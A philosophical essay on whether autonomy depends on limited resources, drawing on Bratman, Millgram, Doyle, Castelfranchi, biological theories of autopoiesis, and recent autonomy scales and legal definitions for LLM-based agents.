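*Rational Planning Agency* gives two practical reasons for planning. Planning suits our limited resources, and it helps us organise our lives over time and with other people.

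The first ground would largely disappear for an unlimited planner, which could reconsider everything at every moment without wasting any time. It would also have less reason to leave its plans partial. A *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains partial plans by resource limits, though Bratman and colleagues also explained them by agents' inability to foresee how the world will change. If the planner didn't know whether the bookshop would be open, it could work out in advance what to do in either case, or wait and see, since it would need no time to think when it got there.

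The second ground would partly remain. Suppose two unlimited planners want to meet at a station with two equally convenient entrances. Each can calculate everything that follows from what they both know, but none of it favours the north entrance over the south, so they still have to choose one. After one of them announces that it will go to the north entrance and the other agrees, both have a good reason to go there. They need not protect this decision from reconsideration, as busy people might, because reconsidering takes them no effort and will give the same answer.

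Coordination over time is harder, and Bratman discusses it through an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He cannot measure the two values against each other, so neither outweighs the other. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision accords with something he values, so at each moment he governs himself. Yet Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less over time by switching than he would have by keeping to his first decision. If he switched often enough, he might help neither his mother nor the Free French.

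An unlimited planner could be in the same position. It could predict how each choice would affect the mother and the war, but if the two values have no common measure, no calculation will show which to prefer. The earlier argument that an unlimited planner would have nothing to decide, except between equally good actions, depends on its goals ranking every action. If they don't, the planner has other decisions to make and a reason to keep to some of them. Policies about reasons could also be useful to it, because it may have to decide how much weight to give a consideration even when it knows all the facts.

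Even for people, settling matters in advance may be less important than Bratman thinks. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) draws on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by making choices and observing the outcomes. It disputes his claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and that people then turn from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. If deliberation never stops, people are more like the planner that reconsiders at every moment than Bratman's theory implies.

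### Millgram's criticism

Bratman's policies help only people who know roughly what to expect, and Millgram argues that people often do not. He calls human beings "serial hyperspecializers". They learn the standards of one social role, live by them for a while, and may then have to move to a role where those standards are useless.

His main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to trust the advice of his old doctoral supervisor, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of decisions about his career. Within ten years these policies have become disastrous. If he abandons them all and flees the country, most people would say he is now thinking for himself. But on Bratman's account people revise their policies under the guidance of other policies, and the professor has none that covers this situation. The account therefore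 cannot explain how his decision to flee is self-governed.

Philosophers often reply by thinking of a policy that would have covered the case. Millgram answers that even if there were a suitable policy for every situation, it would not follow that one policy could suit them all. He adds that researchers at MIT and elsewhere spent years trying to get intelligent behaviour from systems of rules and failed.

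This objection depends partly on human limits. AIXI gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, so nothing within that range would be entirely unforeseen, and it could work out its responses in advance. So although Bratman designed his theory for limited agents, in this respect it would suit an unlimited agent better. But Millgram also argues that people need experience of a situation to make good policies for it, and more computing power would not supply that experience.

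Millgram thinks that abandoning one's policies with no policy to guide the decision can be the most demanding and admirable form of self-government. Limited foresight gives people occasions to do this, which an unlimited planner might never have. But an agent who never has such an occasion can still be autonomous, just as a professor can who spends his whole career in a peaceful country and never has to flee.

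Millgram also objects that Bratman gives no real argument for moving from "this policy holds my life together" to "this policy represents where I stand". A cover holds a book together, but the words on the cover may not express what the book says. Someone can also spend years elaborating a fantasy about giving away a fortune, with detailed policies for choosing the recipients, and never regard those policies as his real views. This objection has nothing to do with limits, because an unlimited planner could have such a fantasy too, and Bratman would need the same argument in its case.

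### Self-governance as a reason to plan

Even for the people who have them, cognitive limits justify a general habit of not reconsidering plans but do not fully justify keeping to a particular plan. Someone may know that reconsidering on this occasion would take only a moment and lead to a better choice. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram calls refusing to reconsider in such a case plan-worship. Utilitarians have long had the same trouble with rules. If the point of a rule against lying is to produce good results, it is hard to see why anyone should obey it when a lie would produce better ones.

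According to Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, another review of the book, Bratman had earlier justified the norms of planning by their general benefits, especially for people with limited minds, but came to doubt that this was enough. He now adds that people have a reason to follow these norms on each occasion, because they care about governing their own lives and a planning agent cannot do this without reasonably consistent and stable plans. Lund University's *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), a summary of lectures he gave there, lists support for self-governance alongside the benefits for limited minds and for organisation over time and with others.

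Millgram doubts that people care about self-governance as much as this requires. Romance novels and thrillers suggest that many long to be swept away by uncontrollable passions or urgent events. People also have children, which makes planning much harder, and use their phones to rearrange their day from minute to minute. A battalion commander following orders also needs consistent plans, although someone else chose his goal. If his plans are incoherent, he seems to be making the same mistake as a person with incoherent plans of her own. The same explanation should therefore cover both mistakes, but an appeal to self-governance explains only hers.

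Millgram suggests a more favourable reading, in which there may be no fact about where an agent that governs itself by planning stands unless its plans are coherent. Self-governance is then not a further goal that planning serves. This would explain why coherence matters without mentioning any limit on the agent's thinking.

### Doyle's ideal agent

Bratman starts with limited agents and works towards self-government, while the computer scientist Jon Doyle went the other way. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) begins with an ideally rational agent, which at each instant considers all its possible actions, evaluates the likelihood and desirability of every consequence, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Doyle then applies this idea to the agent's own mind, so that the agent also chooses how to change its beliefs, preferences and plans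 by considering the consequences of each change. He calls this *rational self-government*.

Limits come afterwards. The time available limits how rational a real agent can be, and its constitution determines what states of mind it can be in. Rational self-government under these restrictions is *constitutional self-government*.

In Doyle's notation, D is the set of all the attitudes that an agent might have, chiefly beliefs, desires and intentions. A state of mind S is a subset of D, and the agent's history is a sequence of states

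…, Sₜ₋₁, Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁, …

A subset of D need not be a possible state. The constitution can include "laws of thought", which are standing intentions about the agent's own mind. One might be to intend to take an umbrella whenever the agent believes it is raining. A state is legal if it satisfies every law it contains. A state that contains this law and the belief that it is raining is therefore legal only if it also contains the intention to take an umbrella.

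An agent without resource limits can still have a constitution, and a very strict one. Doyle says that the constitution sets a lower limit on rationality, because it provides the reasoning that an agent does automatically, without using time or attention. An expert does a great deal of reasoning automatically, whereas a novice has to think through every step. An agent with perfect logical powers would automatically believe everything that followed from its beliefs and could never be in an inconsistent state, so its constitution would exclude many states that are possible for a muddled person. Resource limits apply to the time and attention that further reasoning takes, and Doyle's definition of rational self-government does not mention those limits.

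His preface, however, describes rational self-government as an agent's reflecting on its "circumstances, abilities, and limitations" to guide its own reasoning, including how much reasoning it does. This could mean that the agent must have limitations to reflect on, or that it can take account of whatever limitations it has, which an unlimited planner could also do.

In Doyle's theory, an ideal agent also has something to govern. Suppose an agent's preferences are too vague to give each action a single expected utility. Action A might be worth anything from 4 to 7, and action B anything from 5 to 6. By Doyle's definition, an action is rational only if its lowest value is at least as high as the highest value of every alternative. A fails because 4 is less than 6, and B fails because 5 is less than 7. Before the agent can act rationally, it has to adopt further preferences, and it could not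 work out which ones to adopt just by computing faster.

The agent's desires may also conflict. Doyle says that reflecting on them would be worthwhile even with "perfect self-omniscience". For example, an agent might want a quiet life and know exactly how many of its other desires this would frustrate. It would still have to choose between putting up with the frustration and giving up one of the desires. Doyle connects such choices with Frankfurt's idea of attitudes towards one's own attitudes, which he calls the backbone of rational self-government.

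Doyle sees a danger in this freedom. Agents that choose how they will develop have to ask whose values to use. They can use those they have inherited or adopted, but can then ask why they should have them. Doyle thinks this questioning can lead to a state in which it is rational to give up all values and beliefs. Most people are too timid to question their deepest desires, and he thinks they are right to be. An unlimited agent could examine everything at once, but it would usually keep its self intact even without a limit, because it would judge any change by the values it already had, and giving them all up would rarely serve them well.

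The order of Doyle's definitions does not by itself prove that self-government needs no limit, because an idealization can remove something that the idealized activity depends on. Physicists can describe motion without friction, for example, but they cannot explain walking without it. We therefore have to look at what the ideal agent can still do. It can decide between conflicting desires, adopt preferences where it had none, and let these choices guide its later thought and action. Frankfurt and Bratman count much the same abilities as self-government in people. The ideal agent has no reason to ration its attention, but Doyle treats such rationing only as a way to conserve resources.

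## Dependence on energy, materials and other agents

An agent with unlimited computing power may still need an external source of energy. Researchers disagree about how such needs affect autonomy. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone treat autonomy as a kind of independence, so an agent becomes more autonomous as it needs less from others. Francisco Varela and other theorists who start from biology think of autonomous systems as ones that keep producing themselves, which living things do with energy and matter from their surroundings. A being that needed nothing would be completely independent but might not be autonomous in the biological sense.

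### Autonomous from whom, and for what

In Castelfranchi's dependence theory, autonomy is relative, so "she is autonomous" is incomplete, just as "she is taller" is. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) describes an agent X as autonomous from Y, in a context C, with regard to a goal G. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) also includes a resource that the agent needs.

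Suppose a woman needs transport to get to work. On a dry day she can cycle, so she is autonomous from her neighbour, who has a car. When it snows she can't cycle and has to ask him for a lift. Only the context has changed, but she now depends on him. She is still autonomous from him when it comes to cooking dinner.

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) gives a more exact condition. Agent i depends on agent j for a task τ, in context c and at time t, when both of these hold:

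- LoPow(i, τ, c, t)
- Pow(j, τ, c, t)

"Pow" means the agent has the abilities and resources for the task, so its probability of success is above some high threshold. "LoPow" means the probability is below some low threshold, and anything in between is uncertain. The paper also counts an agent as dependent if its own resources are merely less convenient to use. That seems too broad, because someone who could easily walk to work would then depend on any neighbour who offered a lift.

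An agent's autonomy depends on energy, materials and other agents whether or not anyone knows it, but an agent cannot use a power it doesn't know it has. If a woman remembers that she has snow tyres in the shed for her bicycle, she becomes more autonomous without acquiring anything new.

Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte worked on dependence in a 1995 book. According to the summary in Institutional Robotics' *Bounded autonomy* (2007), an autonomous agent must be able to generate new goals as means to its existing ones, but its dependence on resources and other agents limits its autonomy. In the same summary, autonomous agents are not self-sufficient, "except for heavenly beings". This exception matters for the removal test because a heavenly being needs no resources and is still autonomous.

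Dependence theory's definition of autonomy mentions resources but does not require them to be limited. Naming a resource only specifies which kind of independence is meant. If a woman who depends on her neighbour's car had a snowplough and endless fuel, she would no longer need the car, and under the theory she would be more autonomous.

### Kinds of dependence

Castelfranchi and Falcone list several kinds of autonomy, including independence, goal autonomy, norm autonomy, autonomy in delegation, discretion and control autonomy. Schillo and Fischer (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, explain several kinds of dependence that they take from Castelfranchi's work. A courier who works for a delivery firm could have all of these:

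| Dependence | What it means | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agent cannot perform some action that its goal requires | She cannot repair a puncture |
| Resource | The agent needs something that another agent has, which may be time | She rides the firm's bicycle |
| Goal | Another party restricts the agent's choice of goals | Her contract forbids her to deliver for rival firms |
| Planning | The agent relies on another agent to devise its plan | A dispatcher works out her route |
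| Deontic | The agent waits for another agent to permit, forbid or require an action | She needs the dispatcher's permission to leave a parcel next door |

Owning a bicycle would remove only the courier's resource dependence. She would still have to follow the dispatcher's route, however many bicycles she owned. A large fortune might let her resign, which would end the other kinds of dependence too, unless her contract gave her no way out. Schillo and Fischer treat the freedom to leave an organisation as a separate kind of autonomy, which they call exit autonomy.

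The firm also provides the courier with customers and equipment she would not have on her own. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that a group can increase its members' autonomy as well as limit it. Schillo and Fischer therefore deny that autonomy is a single quantity. An agent that needs less is more autonomous in one respect, but there may be no total amount of autonomy to compare.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. A courier has executive autonomy if her dispatcher gives her only an address and lets her find her own way. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi describes the complete form of autonomy as having one's own goals, so control over how to carry out somebody else's goals is not enough.

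### How an agent protects its beliefs and goals

An agent with its own goals will meet others who want to change them. Castelfranchi describes a "double filter" that protects both the agent's beliefs and its goals from outside influence.

The filter for beliefs relies on relevance, credibility and the agent's competence at examining its own mind. Promises and threats do not work on beliefs. For example, the firm can pay the courier to say that a road is safe, but the payment gives her no reason to believe it.

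The filter for goals lets an agent adopt another's goal only when that serves a goal it already has. Others therefore have to influence the agent's goals indirectly, perhaps by convincing it that helping them serves its own goals. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith's remark that butchers provide our dinner out of regard for their own interest. The butcher adopts the customer's goal but is still self-motivated. Castelfranchi adds that a self-motivated agent need not be selfish, since people sometimes adopt another person's goal for that person's sake.

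An unlimited planner could have both filters, but unlimited resources don't guarantee them. A person with unlimited money could still believe and want whatever the last visitor suggested. Needs do, however, give other people a way to get their goals past the filter for goals. The courier needs wages, so she has a reason of her own to do what the dispatcher wants. If she inherited a fortune, the dispatcher would have to offer her a different reason. This fits Castelfranchi's view that social dependence and power relations limit autonomy.

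Castelfranchi remarked in 2012 that resources are only means to goals, but that remark doesn't specify which conflicts between goals extra resources would settle. His 2011 lecture separates conflicts that come from scarcity from those that come from logic. More money would help a courier who can afford a holiday or a new bicycle but not both, but it wouldn't help her if she wanted to marry and also stay single.

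### Robots that feed themselves

Roboticists have often used "autonomy" to mean something closer to executive autonomy. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007) contrasts their technical sense, the independent performance of tasks, with philosophers' concern for the capacity to choose one's own goals. Froese and colleagues report that, in one sense, even a remotely controlled Mars explorer counts as an autonomous agent.

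The biologist David McFarland, who applied ideas about animal behaviour to robots, distinguished self-sufficiency from autonomy in the sense of self-direction, much as Bradshaw and colleagues do. On his account, a self-sufficient robot can repeatedly work, find fuel and refuel without running down.

EcoBot was an attempt at a self-sufficient robot, powered by fuel cells in which bacteria broke down organic matter and produced electricity. In a commentary on Thórisson and Helgason's review, Antonio Chella describes EcoBot as able to search for insects and convert them into energy. He calls this "energetic autonomy" because the robot has to think and act to charge its own batteries. An early version, EcoBot-II, did not fit this description because people had to load the dead flies it digested.

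"Self-sufficient" can describe an agent that obtains everything it needs or an agent that needs nothing, and extra energy affects the two differently. An inexhaustible battery would make EcoBot more self-sufficient in the second sense, because the robot would never need supplies, but it would also remove Chella's reason for calling the robot autonomous.

An agent's self-sufficiency and self-direction can differ widely, as two imaginary robots illustrate. Robot A works in a laboratory on a mains cable and decides for itself to map the corridors in the morning and sort the spare bolts in the afternoon. Robot B roams a field, finds fallen fruit and digests it for fuel, but an operator with a joystick steers all its movements between meals.

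Robot A would not count as autonomous in Brooks's usage, because of its cable. On Castelfranchi's theory, A is autonomous in its goals but depends on the laboratory for electricity, while B is autonomous in its fuel supply but depends on the operator for almost all its goals. If autonomy means self-direction, A has much more of it than B.

With inexhaustible batteries, robot A would go on choosing its own projects. Robot B would stop looking for fruit, the only activity it had directed itself, and the operator would steer it all the time. The energy limit gave B an occasion to direct itself, but A can direct itself without such a limit.

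A technician who can unplug A has power over it. If he threatens to unplug it unless it sorts the bolts, A has a strong reason to obey, just as the courier has a strong reason to obey the dispatcher. Someone could object that this power makes A's independence an illusion, but if the technician never interferes, A's choices are its own. The threat to those choices comes from his control of the electricity supply rather than from A's use of electricity.

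If the operator also steered B towards the fruit, B would still run without deliveries, but the operator would be finding the fuel. Finding one's own fuel therefore involves a little self-direction, while choosing one's own goals involves no self-sufficiency.

### Systems that produce themselves

Neither robot is autonomous in the biological sense, because people made its parts and would have to replace them. Varela and Humberto Maturana developed this sense from their theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit.

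The standard case is a living cell. Chemical reactions inside it make the molecules of its membrane, which would decay if the reactions stopped for good. The membrane holds the chemicals together, and if it burst, they would drift apart and the reactions would stop.

Varela also wanted a general definition of autonomy that did not require the physical production of parts. Froese and colleagues report that in 1979 he defined an autonomous system as one whose processes depend on one another for their generation and realisation, and together make up a recognisable unit. His "Closure Thesis" states that every autonomous system is organisationally closed, meaning that the processes that maintain it form a loop. Matter can still enter and leave such a system, as when a cell takes in food and expels waste.

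Varela's definition requires a system's processes to depend on one another, but it does not mention energy or require dependence on an outside supply. A diamond lasts a long time as a distinct unit without needing any process to maintain it, so it does not satisfy the definition.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman refers to energy explicitly, requiring that an autonomous agent be able to perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) explain the idea in terms of work, which is a constrained release of energy. Petrol burning in an open dish mostly just heats the air, but in an engine the cylinder walls channel the expanding gas so that it pushes a piston.

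Building the cylinder also takes work. Kauffman sums up the resulting circle as "work begets constraints begets work". A cell completes this circle by using energy to build its membrane and other structures, which then channel the energy it uses later. A car engine does not complete it, because it does not build its own cylinders.

Kauffman's definition requires energy but does not require it to be scarce. A bacterium in an inexhaustible bath of sugar would still be autonomous under this definition, because it would still have to take in the sugar and use it to rebuild itself. It would therefore still perform work cycles, and its processes would still depend on one another.

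Biological theorists call a system precarious if it falls apart unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. A bacterium in a sugar bath is precarious however much sugar it has, because its parts still decay and its chemicals still drift apart. If they didn't, it would have nothing to rebuild and would not be precarious. These theories might therefore exclude a being that needed nothing.

### Why a candle flame does not qualify

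Precariousness is not sufficient for autonomy, because a candle flame is precarious too. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if this process stops. It can even recover from a small puff of air, because its temperature rises again and restores the upward flow.

Moreno and colleagues argue that the flame is not autonomous, because it only reacts and does not select actions. They also discuss Howard Pattee's argument that a system acts only if it has alternatives to select from. A tree that springs back after a gust of wind has no alternatives, because the laws of physics determine what it will do. On Pattee's account, an autonomous system has internal constraints that steer its processes in one of several possible directions.

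A cell, for example, pumps ions across its membrane, against their natural direction of flow, to keep too much water from entering and bursting it. This takes energy and a chain of internal reactions. Moreno and colleagues call the processes that produce the cell "constitutive" and those that control its exchanges with the environment "interactive". In their view, autonomy requires both.

Ezequiel Di Paolo similarly requires an autonomous agent to be adaptive as well as self-producing. It has to distinguish better conditions from worse ones and regulate its behaviour accordingly, in precarious circumstances. Some bacteria do this when they swim towards a higher concentration of glucose. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a system could in theory produce itself without being able to compensate when conditions got worse. Di Paolo would not call such a system an autonomous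 agent. He thinks that a system either produces itself or does not, but that adaptivity comes in degrees.

Moreno and colleagues also think autonomy has degrees, and their view here is surprisingly close to Castelfranchi's. They associate increases in autonomy with changes that make a system more independent of its environment or give it more control over how the environment affects it. A mammal can stay active on a cold night that would slow a lizard down, but it has to eat several times as much as a lizard of the same size. In Castelfranchi's terms, the mammal is more autonomous from the weather but less autonomous from its food supply.

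This comparison depends on what counts as part of the system. IAS-Research's *Outonomy project description* (2020) proposes widening the concept of autonomy to include relevant parts of the environment a system relies on. The project's hard cases include the microbes that live in the human body and the relationship between mother and foetus. If a woman's gut bacteria are part of her, she is not getting outside help when they help her digest a meal. As with the mathematical measures, moving the boundary can change how autonomous a system seems without changing what it does.

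### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Almost no system that engineers call autonomous meets the biological standard. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe explained in 1974 that a machine's existence as a unit does not depend on its operation. A robot switched off for a month will still be there afterwards, whereas a cell that stops all its activity for that long will usually have fallen apart.

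Froese and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. Behavioural autonomy is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, regardless of whether a designer or the system itself determined what the system is. Constitutive autonomy belongs to systems that constitute their own identity, as cells do. They complain that behavioural definitions are often so easy to satisfy that the concept risks becoming meaningless, while constitutive definitions are precise but mostly restricted to organisms. They propose treating the two as separate dimensions of autonomy.

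| Case | Needs energy | Needs someone to supply it | Sets its own goals | Produces itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, on a mains cable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot B, which finds fuel but has an operator | Yes | No | Only when it needs fuel | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | Only in a loose sense | Yes |
| Indestructible being with its own projects | No | No | Yes | No |

The indestructible being does best on independence and goals, and fails only on self-production. The bacterium is nearly the opposite. It produces itself, but has goals only in the sense that it tends to seek what keeps it going. Calling both "autonomous" without further explanation would hide these differences.

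Computer simulations raise the question of whether autonomy requires physical energy. Varela, Maturana and Uribe published the first model of a self-producing, or autopoietic, system in 1974, and researchers still disagree about whether a simulated system could be autopoietic. A simulated cell can fall apart when its processes stop, even though it consumes no physical fuel within the simulation. If such cells count as autonomous, precariousness matters to autonomy but physical energy does not. Kauffman's thermodynamic condition would exclude them. Moreno and colleagues also object that models without energy hide how closely self-maintenance and action are connected in real organisms.

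### Whether something has to be at stake

Precariousness may be part of being alive rather than part of being autonomous. Moreno and colleagues call autonomy the main feature of life and suggest that people might call a truly autonomous artificial system alive. If "autonomous" means something so close to "alive", we should expect robots not to qualify, and their failure to qualify is little evidence of whether they direct themselves.

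Tomczyk argues that an autonomous system does not itself need to be alive. She uses three conditions for agency from Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde:

- individuality: the system is distinct from its environment;
- asymmetry: the system is a source of its own activity and does not merely react;
- normativity: the system regulates its activity according to norms of its own.

None of the conditions mentions life. Tomczyk thinks a group of people can satisfy them, and so can a person together with a device that supports the person's thinking, although neither system is alive as a whole. However, she says that these systems satisfy the conditions only because they have living parts, so they cannot show that autonomy is possible without any life. She also suggests that non-biological processes could produce an autonomous agent that would function just like an organism without being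 alive. But such an agent would presumably still have to maintain itself, so Tomczyk's argument may separate autonomy from life but not from precariousness.

The same is true of attempts to find autonomy in behaviour instead of metabolism. *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems* (Aguilera, 2016) extends biological autonomy to an agent's behaviour as it interacts with its environment, without requiring the agent to produce its own material parts. A habit of evening walks might be a simple example. Each walk makes the next one more likely. The habit doesn't build any cells, but it is still precarious because it fades if the walker stays at home for long enough.

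To separate autonomy from precariousness, we need an agent that does not have to maintain itself, such as the indestructible being. Defenders of the biological view can reply that nothing would matter to such a being. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without it. A temperature of 20 degrees matters only to the householder, not to the thermostat. As Tomczyk presents the normativity condition, agents act to sustain themselves because their existence is valuable to them, and an outside observer cannot supply this value.

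Her example is a person with Parkinson's disease. The tremors come from within the person, but the person is not the agent of them, because a genuine action should realise some value of the agent's own and help to maintain the agent.

This reply combines two claims. The first is that an agent directs itself only if its goals matter to it. This is plausible, since a goal that did not matter to the agent might be only an engineer's label. The second claim, that things can matter to an agent only if its survival is at risk, is much more doubtful. We can explain why the tremors are not actions by saying that the patient does not intend them, without mentioning survival. Moreno and colleagues themselves say that in more complex agents the motives for behaviour cannot be reduced to survival.

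A hunger striker risks her life for a cause that matters more to her than staying alive. A defender of the biological view could answer that the striker can care about causes only because she is a living creature with needs. That may correctly explain how caring arose in animals. But it would make precariousness a cause of autonomy rather than a defining condition, just as radio delay was the reason NASA built autonomous spacecraft.

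Suppose the hunger striker learns that she no longer needs food and cannot be injured. She will have to find another way to protest, but she has no obvious reason to stop caring about the prisoners she was trying to free, and she can still decide what to do for them. If she was autonomous before, it is hard to see why she would not be now.

But she acquired her values while she was vulnerable, so her case does not settle what to say about a being that was never vulnerable. If engineers built an indestructible machine and gave it a goal, a critic could say that the goal mattered only to the engineers. Making the machine precarious would not answer the critic. The engineers could build a thermostat that fell apart whenever the room got colder than 18 degrees, and few people would think that the temperature mattered to the thermostat. A biological theorist would say that the machine also has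 to produce itself, but a bacterium does that, and it is far from obvious that anything matters to a bacterium.

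## Definitions and autonomy scales for today's AI agents

Recent definitions of autonomy mostly concern how much an AI agent will do before somebody checks on it. People who deploy agents at work want to know this, and they rarely ask whether anything matters to the agent.

These agents run on large language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes them as working in a loop. The model plans a step, surrounding software called a harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. The harness can also make the agent wait for a person's approval at certain points. The report's glossary defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. An agent with high autonomy decides and acts on its own, while one with low autonomy often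 stops for approval. The glossary covers the tools, permissions and systems within the agent's reach in a separate entry, "action space". The definition of autonomy does not mention computing power, time or money.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to run without user involvement. The user is whoever made the original request, possibly another AI agent, and involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. Feng and colleagues started from a common robotics definition, the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period of time", but their own definition doesn't mention duration.

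The five levels are named after the user's role. The running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks between them. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
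3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The user's main job is to give approval.
5. **Observer.** The user watches the agent work.

The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues thus reverse the removal test by keeping the resources fixed and changing the autonomy. Since the same resources are compatible with every level, resources cannot determine the level.

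Feng and colleagues treat limited tools as a limit on *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may be highly autonomous if it does sums in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The separation is less clear in practice, because an agent that lacks something may have to involve its user. In the level 2 example, the agent cannot read an article behind a paywall, so it tells the user, who decides to skip it. At level 3, the agent may have to ask for sign-in details. An agent with a subscription and a password would have fewer reasons to interrupt its user. A shortage can therefore reduce an agent's autonomy, which does not support the view that autonomy requires limited resources.

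### Scales based on tasks and on control of the program

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They understand autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The control usually comes from a "principal", the person or people the agent works for, but it can also come from another AI system or a "control mechanism". They adapted their autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars.

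| Level | What the agent can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2: partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
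| A.4: high | All tasks independently, in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
| A.5: full | All tasks | Nothing |

Unlike Feng's levels, these depend partly on how many tasks the agent can do. An agent that kept running out of memory might be unable to do most of its tasks, and so fall short of A.3 even if nobody was supervising it. More memory could raise its level. But no level requires the agent's memory or other resources to be limited. A planner with unlimited resources could be at A.5, or at A.0 if it could act only as its principal dictated.

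Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify the effect of tools mainly under efficacy. They point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale based on who controls how the program runs. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer has written, and above that it chooses a tool and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the top level, the model writes new code and runs it.

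Karpathy's overnight agent seems to belong at the top of this scale because it writes and runs new code, even though each of its experiments has a five-minute limit. If Karpathy had to approve every edit, the agent would still write and run new code, but it would have much less autonomy under Feng's definition.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". If a time limit is a predefined constraint, an agent that cannot exceed its time limit is not fully autonomous. The phrase probably refers to constraints on what the code can do, because at the level below full autonomy people still determine which functions exist. On either reading, removing a constraint can only help an agent qualify as fully autonomous.

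### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act uses autonomy to help determine which software the law covers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) defines an AI system in part as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act's *Recital 12* explains this phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. Neither passage mentions a limit on computing, energy or money.

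The guidelines, which are not legally binding, set a very low threshold for autonomy. They exclude only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. A system that needs a person to enter every input still qualifies if nobody manually controls or exactly specifies its output. By this standard, a chatbot that responds only when asked a question has some autonomy.

A thermostat probably has some autonomy too, but that does not make it an AI system under the Act. The Act also requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and it is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

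The legal definition deals with resources under the term "machine-based" rather than under autonomy. According to the guidelines, that term covers hardware such as processors, memory and storage, so an AI system must have some computing resources. The guidelines set no maximum, and they count even advanced quantum computers as machines.

The European Commission says that the capacity to infer is key to bringing about a system's autonomy. Its guidelines cite ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, which defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". This definition doesn't limit the number of premises or the time the reasoning takes, so an unlimited planner that instantly drew every conclusion from what it knew would still be making inferences.

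### Bounded resources in Foster's account

Foster (2026) makes limited resources part of agency. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, he argues that computer scientists need a concept of an agent alongside older ones such as the process, a running program managed by an operating system. He writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". He uses "agency" for persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it runs, "under bounded resources", in an environment that includes people and is not completely specified.

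Foster then gives a working definition of an agent with four parts, (*G*, *Π*, *M*, *E*):

- *G* is a specification of the agent's goal, which may be incomplete or change over time.
- *Π* is a policy generator, which works out what to do from the goal, observations, memory and available capabilities.
- *M* is memory that persists and influences later behaviour.
- *E* is the agent's interface with its environment, meaning the actions it can take and the observations it can receive.

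None of the definition's four parts is a budget. Foster calls the definition a conceptual decomposition and leaves the interaction of policies, budgets and constraints to a future formal model. A planner with unlimited resources could have all four parts, so it would satisfy the working definition of an agent but not the earlier description of agency.

Foster mentions bounded resources because of Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which fits every agent that engineers deploy. Foster is writing largely about the trouble such agents cause, including runaway costs. But the theory describes the conditions in which agents work, and Foster does not argue that a system without those limits would fail to pursue goals.

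Foster treats autonomy as one of four properties of agentic systems, along with persistence, goal-directedness and operation in an open environment. He calls a system autonomous if it decides when to act instead of only responding to outside requests, so he does not define autonomy by bounded resources. A chatbot that only answers questions is not autonomous in this sense, although it has some autonomy under the Commission's guidelines.

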